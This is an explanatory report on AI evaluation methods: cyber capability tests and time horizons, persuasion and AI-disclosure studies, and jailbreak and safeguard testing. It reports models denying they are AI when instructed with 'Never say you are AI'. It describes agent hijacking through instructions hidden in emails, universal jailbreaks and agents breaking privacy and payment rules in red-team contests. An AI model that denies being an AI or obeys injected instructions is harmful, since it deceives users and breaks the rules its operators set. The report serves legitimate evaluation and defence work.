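Evaluators usually cap how many tokens a model may use on each attempt. The cap greatly affects results in cyber tests, because a model may use millions of tokens trying ideas, reading error messages and starting again, and can fail just because it ran out of tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this with AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and "The Last Ones". They plotted each model's score against the tokens it had used and asked whether the curve was still rising at the cap. Their measure of growth is

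(score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

Dividing by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.301, converts the gain from a doubling of tokens into the gain from a tenfold increase. For example, a model that scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million gains about ten percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treated anything below one point per tenfold increase as a plateau.

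By that rule, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at the cap of 50 million tokens. On the cyber range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off: Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, while completing few of the steps, and the newer version of Mythos Preview, while completing most of them.

McFadyen and colleagues also examined how models improved from one generation to the next. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models had more tasks within reach and solved those tasks more consistently and with fewer tokens. The gains in reach and consistency were larger on harder tasks.

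A single score at a low token cap can make a new model look only slightly better than an old one, even when ten times as many tokens would reveal a much larger difference. Evaluators should publish the whole curve of scores against token budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. The low end shows what a user with little money could do, and the high end is closer to what a state or a rich criminal group could do.

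### Cyber time horizons

When nearly every new model passes the same tasks, a percentage score is a poor measure of how fast models are improving. AISI therefore also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success. AISI measures task length by the time a human expert would need.

The usual way to calculate a time horizon is to fit a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

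odds of success = (*T* ÷ *t*)^*b*,

where *T* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* shows how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, log(odds) = *b* × (log *T* − log *t*), which is why evaluators fit success against the logarithm of human time.

Suppose an invented model has *T* = 64 minutes and *b* = 1, so its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Its odds are 1 to 1 (50%) at 64 minutes, 2 to 1 (67%) at 32 minutes and 4 to 1 (80%) at 16 minutes, which makes its 80% time horizon 16 minutes. If its success fell off more gradually, with *b* = 0.5, its 50% horizon would still be 64 minutes but its 80% horizon would be only 4 minutes, so a long 50% horizon doesn't guarantee a long 80% one.

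AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and only for tasks similar to those in its suite. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

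Leaving any single model out of the February estimate gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate doesn't depend on any one model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering, a related but broader skill. These results are good evidence that the doubling time is a few months, but weaker evidence for the exact figure.

The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. The longest task in the suite takes a person about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. If a model never fails, the data can't show the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, so its horizon could be 15 hours or 50.

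Errors in the human times matter most for the longest tasks. If AISI overestimated the time for every task by the same proportion, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would be unaffected. If it overestimated the times for only the longest tasks, the newest models would seem more capable than they are, and progress would seem faster than it is. AISI can't rule this out because it has few human baselines for those six tasks.

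AISI keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens because older models ran under the same limit, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the cap limits them more than it limited older ones. Although using the same cap makes the comparison consistent, the results probably understate both what the latest models can do and how quickly they have improved.

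### Open and closed models

A developer can monitor a closed model, block some users and withdraw it. The developer loses that control once it releases a model's weights, because anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones therefore gives defenders some time to prepare.

In July 2026 AISI measured the lag between open and closed models by matching each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then counting the months between their release dates.

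| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The last row doesn't fit that estimate, because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and wasn't a leading cyber model even then. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. But a range is closer to a real attack than a set of separate tasks, so I would be wary of relying on the lower figure alone.

 

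CAISI (2026) reached a similar figure by assessing overall capabilities, not just cyber skills. It judged GLM-5.2 to be close to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. AISI matched GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models from before the jump in April 2026, and it warns that the results don't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Kimi K3, released in July, provides early evidence. It averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", just above Opus 4.6, from February, and well below the first version of Mythos Preview, from April. On this one range, it was therefore three to five months behind, but more than 11 steps short of the best American models.

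Price also affects who can use these models. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts help an attacker only if some of them succeed, and V4-Pro usually stalls early. The low price would matter much more if a model this cheap finished one attempt in ten.

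### Ranges without defenders

The main objection to these results is that the tests have no active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber tests must go beyond capture-the-flag tasks and passive, vulnerable systems to include them. "The Last Ones" is also small and was deliberately built with an attack path. A real company's network may have thousands of machines, most of them useless to an attacker, and may have no attack path at all.

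Defenders matter most in long attacks, because every step is another chance to get caught. Suppose each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance of an alarm that ended the attack. About 19% of attacks would escape notice, and a model that finishes 6 attempts in 10 on the undefended range would finish about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would still finish about 43%. Tests on the undefended range can't show which figure is closer, because the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms and so has no reason to avoid them. It might do much better than those attempts suggest if the evaluator told it to avoid detection.

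AISI accepts most of this objection. It claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once it has access, and says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This narrower claim still matters because some organisations have weak defences. AISI advises them to apply security updates, control access and keep proper logs.

Undefended ranges can also make an attack look harder than it is. RAND saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. A test that starts every attempt on a fresh network would not measure this saving.

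AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring, software that watches individual machines, and a response to attacks as they happen. It also wants to track how AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities perform on real systems. Scores on a defended range will depend on the quality of the defence as well as on the model. The same model might score far lower against a skilled team watching 20 machines than against an alarm that nobody reads. AISI could have human attackers of known skill try the same range against the same defence, and compare the model's score with theirs.

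## How societal impact is tested

Tests of societal impact usually require evaluators to recruit participants, because they measure changes in people, such as what they believe after a conversation or how attached they feel to a chatbot. A cyber range, by contrast, can show how far a model gets without involving members of the public. Evaluators of societal impact also need a control group, because people's answers shift for reasons unrelated to the model.

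Suppose participants rate their agreement with a policy at 50 out of 100 before talking to a model and at 60 afterwards. If a control group that chatted about gardening rose from 50 to 52, perhaps because people think harder about a question the second time, the model's effect is 8 points, not 10.

Research on people also needs ethical review because the experiment itself can do harm. For example, participants may come to believe something false from a model's argument for a policy. In February 2024 AISI was still developing its procedures for ethical oversight and data protection. It now regularly runs this kind of research, which it calls human-impact studies and distinguishes from uplift studies of whether a person can do a task.

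### Career advice for an invented teenager

AISI's first published test in this area used invented users instead of human participants. AISI wrote profiles of teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs, which stood in for social class. The model played the teenager's "friend", as it does in some apps, and recommended a main career based on what it had learned over the friendship. AISI chose careers because biased advice could measurably lower earnings.

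One profile described a teenager who liked French and history. When the teenager had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

Because the interests were the same, the difference must come from what the model had been told about the parents. Simulated users are useful because an evaluator can change one fact, keep everything else the same and easily repeat the test on the next model. But AISI gave this profile as an example, so it may be more striking than the rest, and AISI did not publish the model's name or the number of runs.

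The test also can't measure the effect on real teenagers, who may never mention their parents' jobs or may ignore the advice. If one in five mentioned them and one in ten followed the advice, the 80-point gap for this profile would shrink to 1.6 points in the careers they chose. That could still affect thousands of users of a popular app, but nobody knows either fraction. AISI wanted its next tests to reflect realistic user behaviour, and it kept that aim after it dropped bias from its priorities in 2025.

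### How a persuasion experiment works

The largest of these tests concerns political opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The team came from AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. It released the work as a preprint in July 2025, and the journal *Science* published it that December. The experiments followed the same basic steps:

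1. **Recruitment.** The researchers found participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and turned away anyone who failed a short writing test.
2. **First measurement.** Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue.
3. **Random assignment.** Software placed each person in a control group or with a model that had orders to persuade. It also picked one of eight persuasion strategies at random, such as telling stories or citing evidence.
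4. **Conversation.** Participants exchanged between two and ten messages with the model. They could leave after two and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.
5. **Second measurement.** They rated the same statements again. The effect is the difference between the average final ratings of the two groups.
6. **Accuracy check.** A language model with web search rated 466,769 factual claims from the conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

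Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they can become different if people drop out. If everyone who found the model annoying left early, the model would look more persuasive than it was. Between 2% and 4% of participants left after assignment. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that these people had not changed their minds at all, and the main results held.

The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial training stage. An evaluator who tests a model once and assumes that later versions behave the same way could therefore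 miss a larger change than a tenfold increase in computing power would produce.

Testing only the leading models would also miss how persuasive small models can become. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of 12 candidate replies would shift a person's opinion most, then used it to choose a small open model's replies. That raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

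Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Its claims were often wrong, though. The fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the more persuasive GPT-4o the share was 62% under the evidence strategy and 78% under the others. The errors didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. A suite should therefore score accuracy separately from persuasion, because two models could be equally persuasive while one misinforms far more people.

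### Models against expert persuaders

These scores lacked a human baseline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), first released in June 2026, provided one. Researchers from AISI, Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. Participants didn't know whether a human or a model was trying to persuade them, and the control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

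The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policies.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

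The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance. (The last row compares them with AI in the same experiment. On that basis, the uncoached debaters had trailed by 6.0 points.)

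The model's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the model to the debaters' pace and message length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The experiment's rules may have held the humans back, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody could paste in text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so a campaigner with prepared answers might do better. The unrestricted model is still the better guide to risk, because a real campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down. The slowed version helps explain the result, since it suggests that the models win more by quantity than by a rhetorical skill that people lack.

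The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to a model or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had previously raised over £800,000 for the charity. On average, participants who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The sums are small, but a donation is harder to dismiss than an answer on a rating scale.

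Committees at the Oxford Internet Institute and AISI approved the research, and all participants gave informed consent. AISI's policy forbids sharing most of the transcripts because they often contain personal data and because someone could use them with the attitude scores to train a more persuasive model. Outsiders can rerun the statistics but can't read most of the conversations, so they have to trust the team's fact-checking.

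### Asking a model whether it is an AI

People may trust a chatbot more, or tell it more, if they think it is human. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI. People write the questions once, and evaluators can then put them to any number of models. This combines the realism of human participants with the low cost of simulated users.

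The researchers first asked 503 British adults when they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. Almost 63% had experienced this, mostly with customer service. Scams and fake dating profiles were rare in the survey, so the researchers also studied 50 Reddit discussions. They then described such situations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked them what they would say next. The participants gave 3,152 typed or spoken answers in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French.

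Only 31% asked directly. Others suggested a video call or asked whether their partner was married, and some gave a command they thought would trip up a machine. A set of 100 mostly machine-written questions was much less varied.

In the test itself, a model plays a role such as a bank's customer service agent and then receives one of the human questions. A second model sorts the answer into an admission, an evasion or a claim to be human. Its decisions agreed closely with human markers on 305 answers, with a kappa of 0.895. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

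When asked directly, the 17 text models identified themselves as AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the six speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question explained 26% of the variation in the text models' results, while the choice of model explained only 18%. An evaluator who used only a few questions could therefore rank two models in the wrong order because the wording suited one of them.

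The researchers also added one sentence to the models' instructions: "Never say you are AI." Among the models that had done best, the rate of admitting to being AI fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell to under 5%, from nearly 90% when it had no role to play. A good score on the basic test is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave if a company instructed it to hide that it is AI.

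These figures leave out the indirect questions, which most people preferred. Gausen and colleagues released them with the test but concentrated on direct questions because the right behaviour is clear. For indirect questions, it can depend on the setting. If a customer asks an AI agent whether it is married, for example, a joke may be harmless on a shopping site but deceptive on a dating site.

### Surveys of emotional use

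Persuasion experiments measure a single conversation, but people may become dependent on a chatbot over months. The AI Security Institute has started by measuring how many people use AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. In its survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the British census, 33% had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% did so daily.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, reports a similar figure for the United States, where 27% of adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between the British 33% and the American 27% isn't evidence that British people are lonelier or more interested in chatbots.

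A survey of AI use can't show whether that use is harmful. AISI looked for signs of dependence in a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, an AI companion app. During one service outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the hourly average, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. These reactions suggest dependence, but the people who post about an outage are those it upsets most. AISI also has no comparison with how people behave when other services, such as a popular game, go offline.

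A randomised trial can separate a model's effect on users from the habits they already had. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial that adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned people to different strengths of the adjustment. The relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking model and weaker with an extreme one, so a test that compared only the two extremes would have underestimated the effect. Emotional conversations also produced more attachment than political ones.

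People can be attached to a chatbot without being harmed by it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* describes a British survey whose lead author, Florence Enock, wants research on when conversations with chatbots complement existing support and when they replace important relationships. That depends on what a person would have done without the chatbot. Someone who talks to it every night instead of calling her sister may lose a lot, but someone who had no one to call may lose nothing.

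### How the EU defines its targets

The EU's AI Office works out scenarios with contractors and takes its targets from them for harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks, as it does for the other lots in its tender. These scenarios must cover a whole population, because a chatbot that can sway or upset one person does not by itself pose a systemic risk.

Manipulation and sociotechnical risks have separate lots because sociotechnical harm can occur without a hostile group. In a hypothetical manipulation scenario, a hostile group might run thousands of chatbots before a referendum. The test would measure how far one conversation moves an undecided voter who thinks she is talking to a person, and the risk model would include how many voters the group could reach. AISI's career-advice test would fit the sociotechnical lot, because the harm would come from many families taking slanted advice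 from a product that works as its maker intended.

The target for disclosure is already clear, but the other targets still need a number. Gausen and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires AI systems to reveal that they are artificial. A model that claims to be human when someone sincerely asks has therefore failed.

### Where to set the threshold

No government has agreed on a level of persuasion or dependence that counts as dangerous, partly because persuasion isn't bad in itself. A biological risk model ends in an event that everyone wants to prevent, but the persuasive skill that could spread a lie about an election has also raised money for Save the Children. A limit on persuasive power alone would apply to both uses.

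One candidate is the human expert, the baseline that evaluators already use in biology. Models have passed it in text conversation, but it is hard to say what should follow, because the persuasive effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people re-rated the policies. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the 2025 study, by contrast, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

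The right threshold therefore depends on the scenario. A campaign that contacts people the night before a vote needs an effect that lasts a day, while one that aims to change a country's attitude to immigration needs either an effect that lasts for years or repeated conversations. Neither study tested whether repetition makes the effect last.

Measurement error also makes a precise limit hard to enforce. With about 1,000 conversations for each human group, the comparisons with AI had a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points either way, about as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in training. If the limit were 14 points and a new model scored 13.5, a developer and a regulator could both claim the result supported them.

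Another objection is that paid volunteers will read long messages that ordinary voters would close. Hackenburg and colleagues largely accepted this in 2025. They wrote that people may not choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey, and called this a critical bottleneck. Their participants stayed well beyond the required two exchanges, but they had already agreed to take part. The 2026 team adds that mass persuasion may depend more on how many people a message reaches than on how much it persuades each one.

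For example, if a chatbot moves its users by 10 points but only 1% of voters talk to it, average opinion shifts by 0.1 points. A television advert that moves its viewers by half a point and reaches half the voters shifts average opinion by 0.25 points.

Participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, without changing their minds. The 2026 team replies that this makes it hard to explain an effect still visible months later. That is a fairly good reply, though the remaining effect is small and the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance. The comparison between models and people is more reliable, because both were tested with the same volunteers under the same conditions, so anything that inflated one score probably inflated the other.

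Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, the AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users had researched election topics with AI in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In the institute's randomised trials, people who looked up political issues with AI gained as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the web, and their belief in misinformation fell by about the same amount. But these participants were looking for information, so the trials provide little evidence about chatbots instructed to change people's minds, as the models in the persuasion experiments were.

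Such an owner would meet little resistance from the audience. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt lied to. This suggests a different threshold, based on how many false claims a model makes when told to persuade, which evaluators can measure from transcripts. This threshold would not flag an honest fundraiser, but it would also miss a campaign that misleads people with carefully selected facts.

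## How safeguards are tested

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may release the model anyway and rely on safeguards to keep that ability from people who would misuse it. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters, often called classifiers, that check users' messages and the model's replies. Some also verify users' identities, ban accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pay outsiders to report weaknesses.

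Testers call a method that defeats these protections a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker who has one can reuse it.

### One set of questions, two scores

A model's capability and the strength of its safeguards need separate scores, but an evaluator can get both by running one set of questions with the safeguards off and then with them on. In the second run, the evaluator first asks the questions directly and then tries to bypass the safeguards.

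Two invented models, each tested on 100 questions, show why the evaluator needs both runs.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, safeguards off | 70 | 10 |
| Questions answered, safeguards on, no attack | 5 | 5 |
| Questions answered, safeguards on, under attack | 90 | 90 |
| Correct answers, safeguards on, under attack | 56 | 9 |

The safeguards on the two models fail equally often, but an attacker gets 56 correct answers from the strong model and only 9 from the weak one. An evaluator who tested only the protected version couldn't tell why the strong model failed to give the other 44. The run without safeguards shows that it can't answer 30 of them correctly, so the safeguards blocked only 14, and the attacker still gets 80% of the correct answers the unprotected model would have given.

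*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends making this comparison for every answer. An answer scores 0 if it is no help and 1 if it is as helpful as the unprotected model's.

### What evaluators measure

The simplest measurement is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. It is easy to collect, but the AI Security Institute warns that it may not indicate risk, because an answer can be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. Evaluators therefore also measure the quality of the help, so a vague reply that counts as full compliance might score only 0.1 for quality.

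Another measurement is expert time, which is how long a skilled tester needs to find an attack that gets a high rate of compliance. It reflects the effort behind the attack, which the compliance rate does not measure.

Evaluators also need to measure over-refusal, which is how often a system refuses harmless requests. A system that refused everything would score perfectly on the other measurements but be useless. Harmful requests are rare, so even a filter with a small error rate can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of those but also 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. The problem is probably worst in subjects with many peaceful uses. The institute notes that subjects with few such uses may be easier to safeguard without hindering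 legitimate work.

### Ten minutes or ten hours

Suppose two hypothetical systems, A and B, each answer 90% of harmful requests under the best attack testers can find, and their answers are equally helpful. But a specialist needed 10 minutes to find the attack on A and 10 hours to find the one on B.

If a novice takes ten times as long as a specialist, he needs 100 minutes to defeat A. He needs 100 hours to defeat B, which is two and a half weeks of full-time work, and many people would give up before then.

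A long search also gives the developer more chances to notice the attacker. An attacker who tries something new every five minutes makes 2 attempts on A and 120 on B. If each attempt carries a 2% chance of a ban, the chance of losing the account is about 4% on A and 91% on B. Real bans would interrupt the testers and make their results erratic, so Clymer and colleagues suggest telling a tester when a ban would have happened and adding a penalty to the recorded time. A second group of testers determines the length of the penalty by trying to get new accounts.

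A system that takes experts longer to break loses much of its advantage if somebody publishes the attack. Anyone can then copy the attack in minutes, and the system is safer than one that is easier to break only if its developer fixes the weakness sooner. Expert time measures the effort of finding an attack for the first time, so evaluators also need to know how quickly the developer responds.

The total also does not show how the time was spent. An attacker might spend ten hours finding one universal jailbreak, or defeating the safeguards separately for 40 requests at 15 minutes each. After five hours, the attacker has nothing in the first case and 20 answers in the second, but only the universal jailbreak is worth passing on to other people. Clymer and colleagues therefore draw a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time.

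### From a score to a decision

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards, including the ones that keep some people out altogether and the arrangements for keeping everything effective.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red teaming, fixed sets of requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect the evidence or check it.
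4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it.

These steps don't settle how strong the safeguards must be. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which the UK AI Security Institute published that May alongside the paper by Clymer and colleagues, proposes comparing the evidence with a threshold. The developer decides beforehand how much extra harm per year would be unacceptable, then estimates whether the model with its safeguards stays below that level.

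In the estimate, safeguards cost the attacker time. Let *Q* be the number of useful requests he can make per day, and *E*(*r*) the number of days he spends defeating safeguards to get *r* requests answered. Then

*p*_safe(*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_open(*r* ÷ *Q*),

where *p*_open and *p*_safe are his chances of success after a given time with the unprotected and the protected model. He makes the same progress with both, but with the protected model he makes it later. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success among people who give up at different times.

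Ticket forgery again serves as an invented example. Each year 100 people try to forge concert tickets. Half give up after 20 days and half after 60, and each success costs the venue £10,000. The chance of success grows by 0.1 percentage points a day without a chatbot and 0.5 points a day with an unprotected one. Forgers ask the unprotected chatbot two questions a day, and testers find that safeguards add a day to each question. A question that took half a day now takes a day and a half, so all progress takes three times as long.

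| | Success in 20 days | Success in 60 days | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2% | 6% | £40,000 |
| Unprotected chatbot | 10% | 30% | £200,000 |
| Protected chatbot | 3.3% | 10% | £67,000 |

The unprotected chatbot adds £160,000 of damage a year and the protected one about £27,000. If the threshold is £30,000, the developer can release the protected version. But if a jailbreak spreads online and cuts the delay to a tenth of a day per question, the added damage rises to about £127,000.

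For this reason, the hypothetical developer in the paper keeps its testers working after release. If the estimated risk is on course to pass the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Using example figures, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that nobody could fix, and the risk took three months to pass the threshold. A month was quick enough in that simulation because attackers needed a long time to do harm. It would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone do great damage within days, a case the paper leaves open.

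Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to guess how many people will try to misuse the model and how long they will persist, and a developer that wants to release its model may prefer the lower guesses. The calculation is still useful because a government evaluator can dispute a particular number more easily than a general assurance that the safeguards are strong.

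### What the tests have found

Safeguards did poorly in the first tests. In 2023, AISI and Faculty AI examined how easily people could defeat the safeguards on language models. AISI reported that basic techniques worked immediately and got the models to help with a dual-use task, one with both peaceful and harmful applications. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours, and relatively unskilled people could carry them out. In some cases, harmful requests didn't trigger the safeguards at all.

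AISI tested four publicly available models in April 2024 and again found their safeguards vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. According to Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs*, all four answered at least a few harmful questions without any attack.

#### The public competitions

A small team can try only a limited number of attacks, so AISI also hosted a public competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people took part, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 leading models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes and awarded $171,800 in prizes.

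About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. If each had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would still have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 97% chance in 100. The attempts weren't independent, since people learn from their failures, but Zou and colleagues found something similar when they tested a selection of the strongest attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 queries.

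The competition's 44 scenarios tested whether agents obey rules such as keeping data private and not making illicit payments, so the results are weak evidence about whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly judged the entries, and Gray Swan listed over-refusals among the failures they would assess.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded against every model at least once, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. Evaluators could therefore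 identify a weak model quickly by testing it with attacks that worked on strong ones. Those attacks would be much less useful for testing a new, stronger model, which may resist every known attack and still be vulnerable to an untried one.

#### The rise in expert time

By late 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the attacks had become much harder to find on some systems. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to defeat the first system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. The first system had a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new attack.

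Safeguards for other systems and subjects have improved much less. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours of work for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies, who works at AISI, also estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

More capable models don't seem to be much better protected. When the institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition, the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into it. If so, developers could strengthen safeguards in the neglected subjects with methods they already use for biology, although filters that don't block legitimate work may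 be harder to build there.

The rise in the expert time needed to jailbreak systems may not last. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, hours of human work no longer measure the full effort behind an attack, so evaluators will also need to report the computing power used.

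Safeguards that eventually fail can still give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". The buffer may be short for cyber-attacks, because open models are so close behind closed ones.

### When testers find nothing

A round of tests that finds no jailbreak can still miss a weakness that attackers will find after release. Suppose one attacker in 1,000 would find a particular weakness. If 30 testers of the same skill try, there is a 97% chance that they all miss it. If 10,000 attackers then try the released system, about ten will find it, and only one of them has to share it for others to use it. When 30 independent testers all fail, an evaluator can rule out, at 95% confidence, only weaknesses that more than about one such tester in ten would find.

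If testers fail to defeat a safeguard, the result applies only to attackers no better than they are. A team may also fail because it is bored, badly paid or reluctant to delay a release. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them a wage plus a bonus for success, replace those who do much worse than the rest, and exclude anyone with shares in the developer. The testers should have at least as much information and money as a real attacker would have. Their task is easier in one respect, because they may attempt the requests in any order, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages.

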